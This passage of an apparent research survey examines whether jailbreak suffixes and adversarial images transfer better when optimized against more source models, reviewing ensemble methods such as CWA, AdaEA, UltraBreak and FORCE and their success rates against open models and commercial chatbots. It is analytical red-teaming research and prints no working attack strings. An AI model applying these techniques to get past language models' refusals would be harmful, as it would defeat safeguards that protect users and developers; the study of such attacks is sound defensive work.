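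Let the failure rate of a suffix be the share of models on which it fails, and let *N* be the number of possible suffixes. If the *K* source models are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ every suffix satisfies

population failure rate ≤ source failure rate + √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2K ]

For a single suffix, the chance of a misleading result on the source models is small. The search could have picked any of the *N* suffixes, so the bound adds up the chances for all *N*, which is where ln *N* comes from.

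For example, if suffixes have 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, N is 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, and ln N is about 207.5. With δ at 1% and four source models, the square root is 5.1. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To reduce the square root to 0.1, the attacker would need about 10,600 independent source models.

The calculation can be sharper when a suffix works on every source model. A suffix that fails on more than a tenth of the population would work on all *K* independent models with a probability of at most 0.9ᴷ. For 10⁹⁰ times this bound to be below 1%, *K* must be at least about 2,000, which is still far more source models than anyone has used for suffixes.

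The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean a suffix will fail to transfer. If the same formula is applied to requests instead of models, the square root for 25 requests is 2.1, which is also too large to guarantee anything. Yet the GCG suffixes optimized on 25 requests in 2023 worked on most new requests. Those new requests came from the same benchmark as the original 25, however, while a commercial chatbot has no comparable connection to the open models in a source set.

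Assigning higher probabilities to more plausible suffixes in advance can give a stronger guarantee. The term ln N then becomes −ln P(s), where P(s) is the probability assigned to suffix s, for example by a language model. Akinwande and colleagues tried this with prompts for sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, using 20 photographs per class. The bound on the error rate was 1.675 when they treated all prompts alike and 0.634 when a language model supplied the probabilities. The measured error rate was 0.138.

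This helps less for suffixes. If a language model gave each token of a fluent 20-token suffix a probability of 1 in 20, the attacker would still need about 3,200 independent source models for a margin of 0.1. GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, and a language model gives gibberish a much lower probability, so most of that reduction disappears.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, also told the language model what the task was before asking it for probabilities. The task was to detect hate speech, and the winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?" With 160 examples, they could guarantee an error rate below about 47%, while the measured rate was 11%. The guarantee depends on knowing beforehand what a good prompt looks like. An attacker would similarly need to know beforehand which strings affect many models, which is what the search is meant to find out.

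### What the models must have in common

If four source models guarantee so little, any observed transfer needs another explanation. Suppose a separate random set of strings, one in a billion, broke each model. About 10⁵⁴ of the 10⁹⁰ strings would still break any given set of four models. A search could find one of them, but the chance that it also worked on a fifth model would still be one in a billion. So when suffixes transfer much more often than random strings would, the sets of suffixes that break each model must overlap more than they would by chance.

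Models drawn independently from one population can still resemble each other closely, because the assumption of independent draws only concerns how the attacker picks them. If they don't, the theorems still hold but lose their practical value, because they only limit how far the attack found can fall short of the best attack, which may itself work on very few models.

Several papers on image classifiers try to identify the structure that models share. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different classifiers learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change to the image can disturb.

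*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a more exact version for small artificial networks, which represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. If one network's arrangement of features is a rotation or mirror image of another's, the two have the same best directions of attack. When the features in the data were all correlated with one another, networks trained from different random starting points came close to this, and 98% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. The structure of the data apparently pushed the networks towards the same arrangement.

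In larger models the overlap can have several causes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found more transfer between detectors that shared an underlying architecture or had the same pretraining. It also warns that a low transfer rate may mean the two models are poorly matched, not that the target is robust. A shared training method can also create a shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that image classifiers trained to resist attacks were sensitive to changes in similar parts of the image even when their architectures differed, and that attacks transferred better among these classifiers than between them and ordinary ones.

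The overlap can also be small when one would expect it to be large. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 100 target networks that differed from their source network only in their random starting weights. On average, an attack found on the source fooled 8% of the targets for handwritten digits and 36% for CIFAR-10 photographs. They then made matching attacks on two source networks that again differed only in their starting weights. The results on the targets agreed in about 80% of cases, but mostly because both attacks failed. After excluding attacks that fooled no target from either source, agreement was 27%, or 14% if the target also had to give the same wrong label as the source.

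Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can predict in practice whether a given attack will work on a given unknown model, and that transfer is less dangerous than most researchers believe. Their design favours this conclusion somewhat, because their method produces images that only just fool the source model, and they never optimized against several sources at once. The conclusion also concerns attackers who must succeed the first time, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, whereas a user whose prompt a chatbot refuses can usually try another.

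Their results do suggest a limit on how much adding source models can help. A population failure rate of 50% could mean that a suffix works on half of the requests for every model, or on all requests for half of the models and none for the rest. Joint optimization can average out quirks that training gave the individual source models, but not those specific to the target.

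## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have attacked image classifiers for longer than language models and with far larger sets of source models, so most of the evidence on whether extra source models help comes from images. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 means the attack may change each value by at most 8. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose.

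### One source model against four

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took five public networks trained on ImageNet and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They held out one network for testing, optimized each attack against the other four together, and repeated this with each network held out in turn. They also optimized attacks against each network alone. For the targeted attacks, they picked labels far from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

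The single-source figures below are for whichever of the four possible sources worked best.

| Target model | Any wrong label, best single source | Any wrong label, four sources | Chosen label, best single source | Chosen label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
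| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted attacks from a single source model already worked on most images, so they had little room to improve. Targeted attacks from a single source nearly always worked on that source but almost never transferred. With four sources, between 11% and 46% transferred. The typical pixel change was about 31 for both kinds of targeted attack in the table, so larger changes to the images do not explain the gain.

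To find out why untargeted and targeted attacks behave differently, Liu and colleagues altered one photograph along two directions and recorded each network's label at every point in the resulting plane. The regions with the correct label had similar borders in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of one network's region usually moved it out of the others' too. Outside those regions the networks often disagreed about the label, and each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct region, while a targeted attack has to move it into a small region that may be in a different place for each network. Liu and colleagues also plotted a plane in the direction of an image optimized against four networks. The regions for the chosen label lined up in all four, and the fifth network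 had a smaller region with almost the same centre. These plots cover a single photograph, so they illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

The table also contains an early sign that the choice of source models matters. Targeted attacks transferred least to VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no closely related models in their source sets, while each ResNet target had two other ResNets in its set.

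The same team sent 100 targeted images made using VGG-16 and 100 made using a set of four networks to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai returned labels close to the target for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the four-network images. This comparison is weaker than the one on open networks because the team judged closeness by eye and the four-network images had larger pixel changes, about 31 versus 24.

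### Better ways to combine the same models

The next improvements came from the search itself. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the source of the analogy between attacking and training, noticed that ordinary step-by-step attacks transferred worse the longer they ran. They blamed overfitting to the source model and added momentum, a running total *g* of past gradients:

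g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← x + a · sign(g)

Here *x* is the image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and *a* is the step size. The method divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries before adding it. GCG with several models also scales each gradient before adding it. On one pair of networks, momentum raised the rate of untargeted transfer from 22.8% to 48.8%.

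Dong and colleagues also compared three ways of combining source models: averaging their losses, their predicted probabilities or their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. With three sources and Inception v3 as the target, averaging losses gave 81.9%, probabilities 83.3% and logits 87.9%, compared with 69.8% for the best single source. Averaging logits also worked best for the other three targets. GCG's joint objective adds up losses, which was the weakest of the three methods for all four targets in this test.

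Targeted attacks that almost always succeeded on the source models usually failed on held-out models. With six source models and a generous perturbation limit of 48/255, the attacks succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on the source models, 11% to 18% of the time on held-out models with ordinary training, and less than 1% of the time on held-out models whose training included adversarial images.

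Later methods gave the source models unequal weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduced one called AdaEA in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. AdaEA tests how far a step along one model's gradient raises the loss of the other source models, and gives more weight to models whose gradients work well on the others. It also ignores parts of the image where the gradients disagree strongly. AdaEA beat equal weighting by 18.5 percentage points on the small CIFAR-10 photographs but by only 3 on ImageNet. RAILS, by contrast, shifts weight towards models that the suffix has not yet broken.

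The tests of different source sets on CIFAR-10 are perhaps more informative than the method. The targets were convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the image.

| Source set | Weighting | ASR on convolutional targets | ASR on transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | Equal | 50.9% | 10.8% |
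| 3 transformers | Equal | 36.7% | 69.8% |
| The same 3 transformers + 1 convolutional | Equal | 43.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 transformers | AdaEA | 36.5% | 72.7% |
| The same 3 transformers + 1 convolutional | AdaEA | 49.7% | 72.8% |

Adding a convolutional network to three transformer source models raised attack success on convolutional targets by 7 points but lowered it on transformer targets by 15. AdaEA's weighting removed the drop, which suggests that it came from how the attack combined the gradients rather than from the extra model itself.

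### From one source model to 64

Most of these studies used fewer than ten source models. The 2024 scaling study by Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one in 2016, used up to 64, ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to vision transformers. The seven target models came from three other families: Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The team ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs using randomly chosen sets of 1 to 64 source models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

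The measured success rates roughly followed

ASR = α log K + C

where *K* is the number of source models, and α and *C* are constants fitted to the data. Because log 2K = log K + log 2, every doubling of the source set adds the same amount, α log 2. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one source model gives 10% and each doubling adds 10 points.

| Source models | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
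|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The second model adds 10 points, while the last 32 add about 0.3 points each. The paper describes the success rate as "converging exponentially", but the formula implies that equal gains need exponentially more models. The formula must also fail eventually, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the invented example, it would fail at 512 models.

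The mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the target label, or a typical error of 5 to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report that α was the same for targets with the same architecture, while *C* varied with the label and other settings. With few source models, the results varied widely depending on which models were drawn.

The trend also held against six defences, including adversarial training and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the picture before classification. It held in untargeted attacks too, although the team had to lower the limit to 2/255 to see it, because success otherwise quickly reached 100%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) likewise found that every method it tested improved as the source set grew from four to six to eight models.

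A larger random set of models averages out more quirks, as the theory assumes, but it is also more likely to contain a model that resembles the target. The study does not separate these effects. In a comparison of three targets for the label "car", the main attack method reached 79% on a ResNeXt model, 65% on a Swin model and 58% on a ConvNeXt model. This ordering is consistent with an effect of resemblance, since ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet and the source pool contained five ResNets, but ResNeXt may simply be easier to fool.

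### When the gradients cancel

The scaling study also found that a simple search can fail when the source set is larger. With plain averaging and momentum, the average size of the combined gradient after ten steps shrank almost to zero as the number of models rose from 1 to 30. The 2016 team had already found that the gradients of its five networks were nearly at right angles to one another. If *K* gradients of equal length are all at right angles, their average is 1/√K as long, or about 18% for 30 models, so a combined gradient close to zero means that the models' gradients also oppose one another.

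Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization then stops making progress. The momentum method moves each pixel by a fixed step regardless of the gradient's size, so the image presumably keeps changing, but in directions that barely improve the attack on the source models as a whole. The method's success still rose with more models, but it was lower than that of the other methods and did not follow the logarithmic trend.

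Their main attack used the Common Weakness Method (CWA) to avoid the problem. In each round, the program takes a small step along the gradient of the first source model, computes the second model's gradient at the new position, takes another small step, and so on through the set. It then uses the total movement as the direction for the real update. This favours changes on which the models' gradients agree. Another method, SVRE, reduces the variance between gradients. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extracts a direction that the gradients share.

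Plain averaging can also work. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the logits of 20 source models and fooled eight target models 93.2% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% for a fixed set of four source models. Their attacks were untargeted and had a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice that of the scaling study. Gradients that cancel each other out may matter less when any wrong label counts as a success and the perturbation can be larger.

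### A few source models at a time

Using all 20 models at every step takes about five times as much computing time and memory as using four. Yang and colleagues therefore drew four of the 20 at random for each of the attack's ten steps. The probability that a given model is never drawn is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so an attack uses about 18 different models on average.

| Source models | ASR, average over eight targets |
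|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 72.6% |
| A new random 4 of 20 at every step | 88.4% |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% |

The random draws achieved about three quarters of the gain from the full set while running only four models at each step. They also beat CWA, SVRE and AdaEA, which scored between 73.2% and 79.8% with four fixed models. Across eight basic attack methods, they beat a fixed set by an average of 8.5 points. The variety of models over the whole search therefore seems to matter more than the number in any one step. Gains came more slowly as the pool grew from 20 to 40 models than from 4 to 20.

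The same paper tested how much variety matters by comparing sets of four source models from one family with a set from four different families. Two of the eight targets were also source models in some runs, which inflates the single-family results. The averages over the other six targets are 55.2% for four VGG networks, 65.6% for four ResNets, 67.4% for four DPNs, 69.9% for four DenseNets and 71.9% for the mixed set. Mixing families helped, but four DenseNets came within 2 points of the mixed set while four VGG networks were almost 17 points behind, so the choice of family can matter as much as whether the set is mixed.

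### CLIP encoders and commercial models

Liu and colleagues extended their study to vision-language models, many of which process images with an encoder like CLIP's. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The attack targets an embedding rather than a label, changing a photograph until its embedding resembles that of a picture of, say, a cat. The team used the image encoders of 12 public CLIP-type models as the source set and asked commercial chatbots to describe the resulting images. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4 judged that the description mentioned the target object.

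| Model | Limit | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8/255 | 58% | 56% | 57% | 40% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16/255 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8/255 | 56% | 38% | 41% | 37% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16/255 | 91% | 80% | 79% | 74% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8/255 | 40% | 38% | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16/255 | 92% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 50% |

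The abstract reports a success rate above 90% against GPT-4o. That holds for three of the five objects at the larger limit, and the average over all five is 86%. The car was the hardest object for every model at both limits. For GPT-4o at 16/255, the success rate is 47 points lower for the car than for the cat, so a single success rate for GPT-4o depends heavily on the choice of object.

All the figures in this table come from the same 12 source models, so they show how well a large set can do but not how much its size contributed. The team varied the number of source models at the smaller limit, using a stricter measure that counted an attack as a failure if the description mentioned noise or poor image quality. Success again rose with the logarithm of this number.

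Other experiments suggest that the gains can level off much sooner. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied images that mislead AI agents into breaking price limits. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time with one source model and 16% with another. Using both raised the rate to 41%, adding a third raised it to 43%, and adding a fourth raised it to 45%. These are rounded figures from a single sequence of models, but they look more like one large jump than a steady gain per doubling. The paper's explanation is that attacking what CLIP-based models have in common is enough to produce most of the transfer. In a preliminary test on separate image encoders, the success rate was 82% on a CLIP encoder, but 45% and 39% on two encoders that the paper classes as non-CLIP.

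The attack method can also matter more than the number of source models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three methods with the same three CLIP models against ten commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The two older methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0%, and their own averaged 77.1%. Their method matches the target picture in several late layers of each source model instead of only the last one, and it penalizes images that work much better on some source models than on others.

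An attack in these tests succeeds when a chatbot describes something that is not in the original picture. The experimenters asked for a description, which the chatbot had no reason to refuse, so the results do not show that an image can make a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak images, which have to do that, are a separate line of research.

### How far the results carry over to text

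**Continuous and discrete input.** An image attack can change every pixel slightly at each step, which lets it make small trade-offs between source models. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but rounding to them changes the image only slightly. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) recommends rounding before testing because several studies did not. GCG swaps whole tokens, so it cannot make a partial change when every swap that helps one model hurts another. Methods such as CWA, which add up many small steps, have no direct equivalent for tokens.

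The search also has far more possible images than suffixes to choose from. With a limit of 8/255, most of the 150,528 values in one of the scaling study's images can take 17 settings, which allows roughly 10^185,000 altered images, compared with 10⁹⁰ suffixes. This makes it easier to find an attack that works on the source models, whether or not it transfers. Image attacks regularly succeeded on almost all of their source models, whereas most of Meade and colleagues' joint searches on Llama 2 failed even on their source models.

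*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the "fooling rate" as the share of attacks that fool the target model among those that fooled the source model. For images this is often close to the share of all attacks that fool the target, because nearly every attack fools the source. For suffixes the two can differ widely, so the definition used affects how to read a transfer rate.

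The logarithmic fit covers six doublings, from 1 to 64 source models. GCG usually uses two to four, which spans only one doubling and lies where results varied most between random source sets in the scaling study. A text experiment that compares one pair of models with one set of four therefore cannot tell whether a difference comes from the number of models or from which models were chosen. Even if suffixes followed the same law, which the image experiments cannot establish, such a comparison could easily miss the effect of adding models.

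**Input formats.** Classifiers with different architectures accept the same grid of pixels, after resizing if necessary, so an attacker can add up their gradients. The early GCG source sets had no such mixture because their models had to share a tokenizer, so the most comparable image experiments use a single family or type of network. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a source set of four related networks did 2 to 17 points worse than a mixed set. In Chen and colleagues' tests, images optimized against three convolutional networks rarely fooled a transformer. The large gains in the scaling study came from a pool of more than 20 architectures, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding another size of Vicuna.

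Most of these image attacks fit one change to one photograph, whereas a universal suffix has to work on many requests as well as many models. It is also unclear whether a suffix is more like a targeted or an untargeted attack. A suffix is optimized to produce a particular opening, as a targeted attack is optimized to produce a particular label, but any harmful answer counts as a success. In 2016, extra source models helped targeted image attacks far more than untargeted ones, so the gain to expect for suffixes depends on which kind of attack they resemble more.

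## Experiments on jailbreak images for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Many open models have three parts: an image encoder such as CLIP's, a language model, and a small connector that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside words. An attacker makes a jailbreak image by adjusting pixels with gradients, as in attacks on classifiers, but aims for a harmful answer, as GCG does. Experiments on jailbreak images therefore test whether larger source sets still help when the attack has to overcome a refusal.

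### Eight source models and no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines different image encoders and language models, and the team built 18 of them itself. The loss was the joint objective used for suffixes, with an image in place of the suffix. The optimization could change every pixel freely and ran for 50,000 steps. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the answers were, and the team converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%.

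The team first optimized images against single models, 30 in all. Every image jailbroke its source model in fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images were universal, but none of them transferred to another model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then built three source sets of eight models and optimized one image against each set. Each image jailbroke all eight of its source models and no model outside the set. Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one and reached the same loss. Much longer searches did not produce transfer either. Unlike Meade and colleagues' joint searches on Llama 2, these searches succeeded completely on the source models, so a failed search cannot explain the lack of transfer.

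### Transfer to near-copies

The team next looked for cases where transfer should be easier. Four Prismatic models shared an image encoder, a language model and the connector's random starting weights. One was trained on a basic dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An image optimized against the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

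The attack also weakened with each additional stretch of training on the same data. The team optimized an image against a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that model. After three passes, the model scored about 40% under the attack, not far above its 30% without it.

An image that broke a model trained in one stage had no effect on a near-copy that had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages. One-stage training updates the connector and the language model together, while two-stage training first updates the connector alone and then updates both. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point, and they suspect that the way image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

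Finally, they pooled nine such models: the one-stage model, its two-stage version, four later checkpoints and three models with extra training data. For each target, they optimized images against one, two or eight of the other models. Transfer to most targets improved with each increase in the number of source models, and scores came close to the maximum with eight. The exception was the two-stage model, to which the images did not transfer even with eight source models. The sets of two already contained models chosen for their closeness to the target, so the gain from two to eight probably comes from the number of models rather than a closer match.

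Adding source models therefore greatly improved transfer when the models were near-copies of the target, but did not improve it when they were varied. An attacker could not easily use this to predict transfer, because Schaeffer and colleagues have no definition of "highly similar", and the two-stage model would have seemed highly similar to the target.

### A report of transfer from three source models

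Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier, that using more source models improves transfer. They optimized images on 25 requests against two versions of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna, then added a third version built on Llama 2. They ran the search twice with all three models, which gave two images. They then tested the images on four other models with 100 new requests.

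| Target model | Two sources, one image | Three sources, one image | Three sources, average of two images | Three sources, either of two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 49% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
| LLaVA | 24% | 25% | 21% | 28% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 34% | 41% | 30% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 23% | 24% | 19% | 33% |

The headline figures, including the 59% for two of the targets, come from the last column, which counts a success when any of several images works. In single-image comparisons, the third source model appears to add 1 to 7 points. But the average of the two three-source images is 3 to 7 points below the two-source image on every target. Two runs of the same search seem to differ by more than any effect of the third model.

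Niu and colleagues also defined success generously, counting answers that merely rephrased the request or partly described the image. Direct harmful answers made up only 25 of the 59 points for MiniGPT-v2 and 6 of the 33 for InstructBLIP.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that the study gives no success rates without the jailbreak image. LLaVA's rate of about 25% is roughly what their own models scored with no attack, and those scores varied by about 10 points from random sampling alone. When they gave LLaVA a request from the study's showcase example without an image, it wrote almost the same answer. The mPLUG-Owl2 result is harder to dismiss because all its successes were direct answers, but without a baseline there is no way to tell how many the image caused.

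### Too much freedom

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak image may fail to transfer because the search has too many images to choose from. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 settings each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 images, far more than the number of possible suffixes. Optimizing against eight models may rule out too few of these images to force the search towards anything that other models share.

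Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, present evidence that working jailbreak images are plentiful. They found two separate images that broke the model Qwen3-VL-8B, then optimized a curve of images leading from one to the other. All 21 images they sampled along the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line between the same two images.

The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, though, because attacks on classifiers also search over a vast number of images and often transfer. The kind of solution the search tends to find must matter too.

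Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to change that preference. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image during the search, so an image can succeed only through patterns that still work after these changes. It also penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

UltraBreak also replaces the usual loss, which counts only the exact words of a target answer. At each position, the new loss averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the result with a weighted mix of the embeddings of the target words still to come. Predicting a word with a similar meaning therefore partly lowers the loss. In plots of the loss around an image, this version was much smoother than the usual one.

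UltraBreak uses a single source model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It rewords each request to tell the model to list steps and begin with a set phrase, so part of its success could come from the text. An ablation without the image separates the effect of the text from that of the image. These are the results on AdvBench.

| Target model | Request alone | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request and image |
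|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the effect came from the rewording. On the other three models, the image added 28 to 62 points. The smallest gain was on GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer and model family. These results, obtained with one source model, are much better evidence of transfer than those of the MiniGPT-4 study. On three small commercial models, the average rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with one, but Cui and colleagues report no test of the reworded text alone on those models.

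Success on the source model can be a misleading sign of transfer. When the constraints on the image were removed, the success rate on another benchmark, SafeBench, rose from 82% to 90% on the source model but fell from 72% to 52% on average across four targets. On AdvBench, adding the unconstrained image to the reworded text raised the success rate on those targets by only about 4 points, which is close to the lack of transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found. They had not tried more sophisticated searches and acknowledged that one might change their results.

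With the constraints, letter-like shapes appeared in the image. Cui and colleagues argue that such shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If they are right, the constraints helped by pushing the search towards shapes that different models interpret the same way.

### Fragile images and repeated tries

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found that with LLaVA-1.5 as the source model, a change of 0.0002 to its weights was enough to make an ordinary jailbreak image fail. This may help explain why further training undid the attack in the checkpoint experiment. Their method, FORCE, searches for images that tolerate more variation and rely less on fine pixel patterns.

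FORCE improved transfer in most tests, but its main results come from trying up to 100 different images per request. On AdvBench, it succeeded on 44% of requests against LLaVA-1.6, compared with 35% for the standard attack. Cui and colleagues measured 21% on the same model and benchmark with no attack and a single try, so repeated tries alone might account for much of either figure. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, FORCE succeeded on only 1% to 5% of requests, even with 100 images.

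More recent figures are much higher. Zhang and colleagues ran FORCE with Qwen3-VL-8B as the only source model and measured average success rates of 66% on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3, compared with about 5% for plain text. The source model, requests and judge all differed from those in the original FORCE tests, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

Their own method reached 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It avoids using a large set of source models, because running many large models at every step takes a lot of compute. It trains two small classifiers per target to predict whether that model will answer and whether the answer will be harmful. The training labels come from the target's observed responses. The final images are tested on the same model whose responses trained the classifiers, so these rates do not measure transfer in the sense used for suffixes.

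### Attacks on inputs and on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, why image attacks fail to transfer between models when text attacks succeed. They distinguish attacks in data space, which change the input, from attacks in representation space, which change a model's internal activations. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks can't unless the models arrange their activations in similar ways.

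They prove this for a simple case. One network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input changes both outputs equally.

If an attack instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the second change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. For the strongest attack of a given size on the first network, the second change is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

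Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the input image transferred well between them, while changes to internal layers mostly did not. The number of source models (one, three, five or seven) made no evident difference. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors fed directly into the model in place of tokens. These rarely transferred between independently developed models but did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose internal representations were very similar.

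Pixels are inputs, so by the proof's definitions a jailbreak image is a data-space attack and should transfer between models that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues treat it as a representation-space attack because the language model receives only the connector's output, not the pixels. Their argument works only if different connectors turn the same adversarial image into different signals.

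In an experiment that supports this, they bypassed the image encoder and optimized the connector's output vectors directly against the language model, and the resulting attacks transferred. That fits the failure on the two-stage model, whose connector was trained differently. But it does not give an attacker a usable image, since they would still have to find one that produces those vectors in each target model.

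The account must also fit the finding that some images made GPT-4o and other chatbots describe objects that weren't there. Gupta and colleagues list several differences between their setting and that of studies that found transfer, such as attacks that did not have to work on many requests. They say it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Text suffixes on the same models

Running GCG on Prismatic models gives the most direct comparison with text. Gupta and colleagues optimized suffixes against pairs of models from one family, using 25 requests, and tried each suffix on 14 other models without any image. Suffixes from all eight pairs transferred to at least some models, whereas images optimized against eight models had not. A single suffix could score anywhere from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

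Transfer seemed stronger to targets with the same language model as the source pair, while the image encoder made little or no difference. When given no image, two Prismatic models with the same language model are close to being two fine-tuned versions of it. Some of these successes may therefore resemble the transfer of images between near-copies, and be weaker evidence of how well a suffix would work on an unrelated chatbot.

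For text experiments, this means the choice of source models matters as much as their number. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to compare sets of source models that differ in size but are equally similar to the target model.

The images optimized against eight models worked on every source model but failed on every model outside their source sets. A suffix's success on all its source models is therefore also weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, and only tests on held-out models can establish transfer. Such success is probably better evidence for a suffix than for an image, because suffixes that work on every source model are much harder to find.

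## Text experiments that vary the number and mix of source models

The best-known text comparison of source sets comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested universality and transfer in separate experiments.

### The 2023 experiments

In the universality test, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on the 25 requests used in the search and the 100 new ones.

| Model | Method | ASR on the 25 requests | ASR on 100 new requests |
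|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 36% | 35% |

The suffixes worked about as well on new requests as on the 25 used to optimize them, so 25 were enough to prevent overfitting to particular requests, at least within this benchmark. On Llama 2, the shared suffix also beat suffixes that GCG optimized separately for each request, which succeeded on only 56% of requests. A search that always found the best suffix for a request should do at least as well as a shared suffix, so GCG probably stops well short of the best one.

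For the transfer test, the team ran GCG twice against the two Vicuna models and once against those two plus two Guanaco models, then tried the resulting suffixes on 388 requests.

| Target model | No suffix | Two Vicunas | Two Vicunas and two Guanacos | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | +13.1 |
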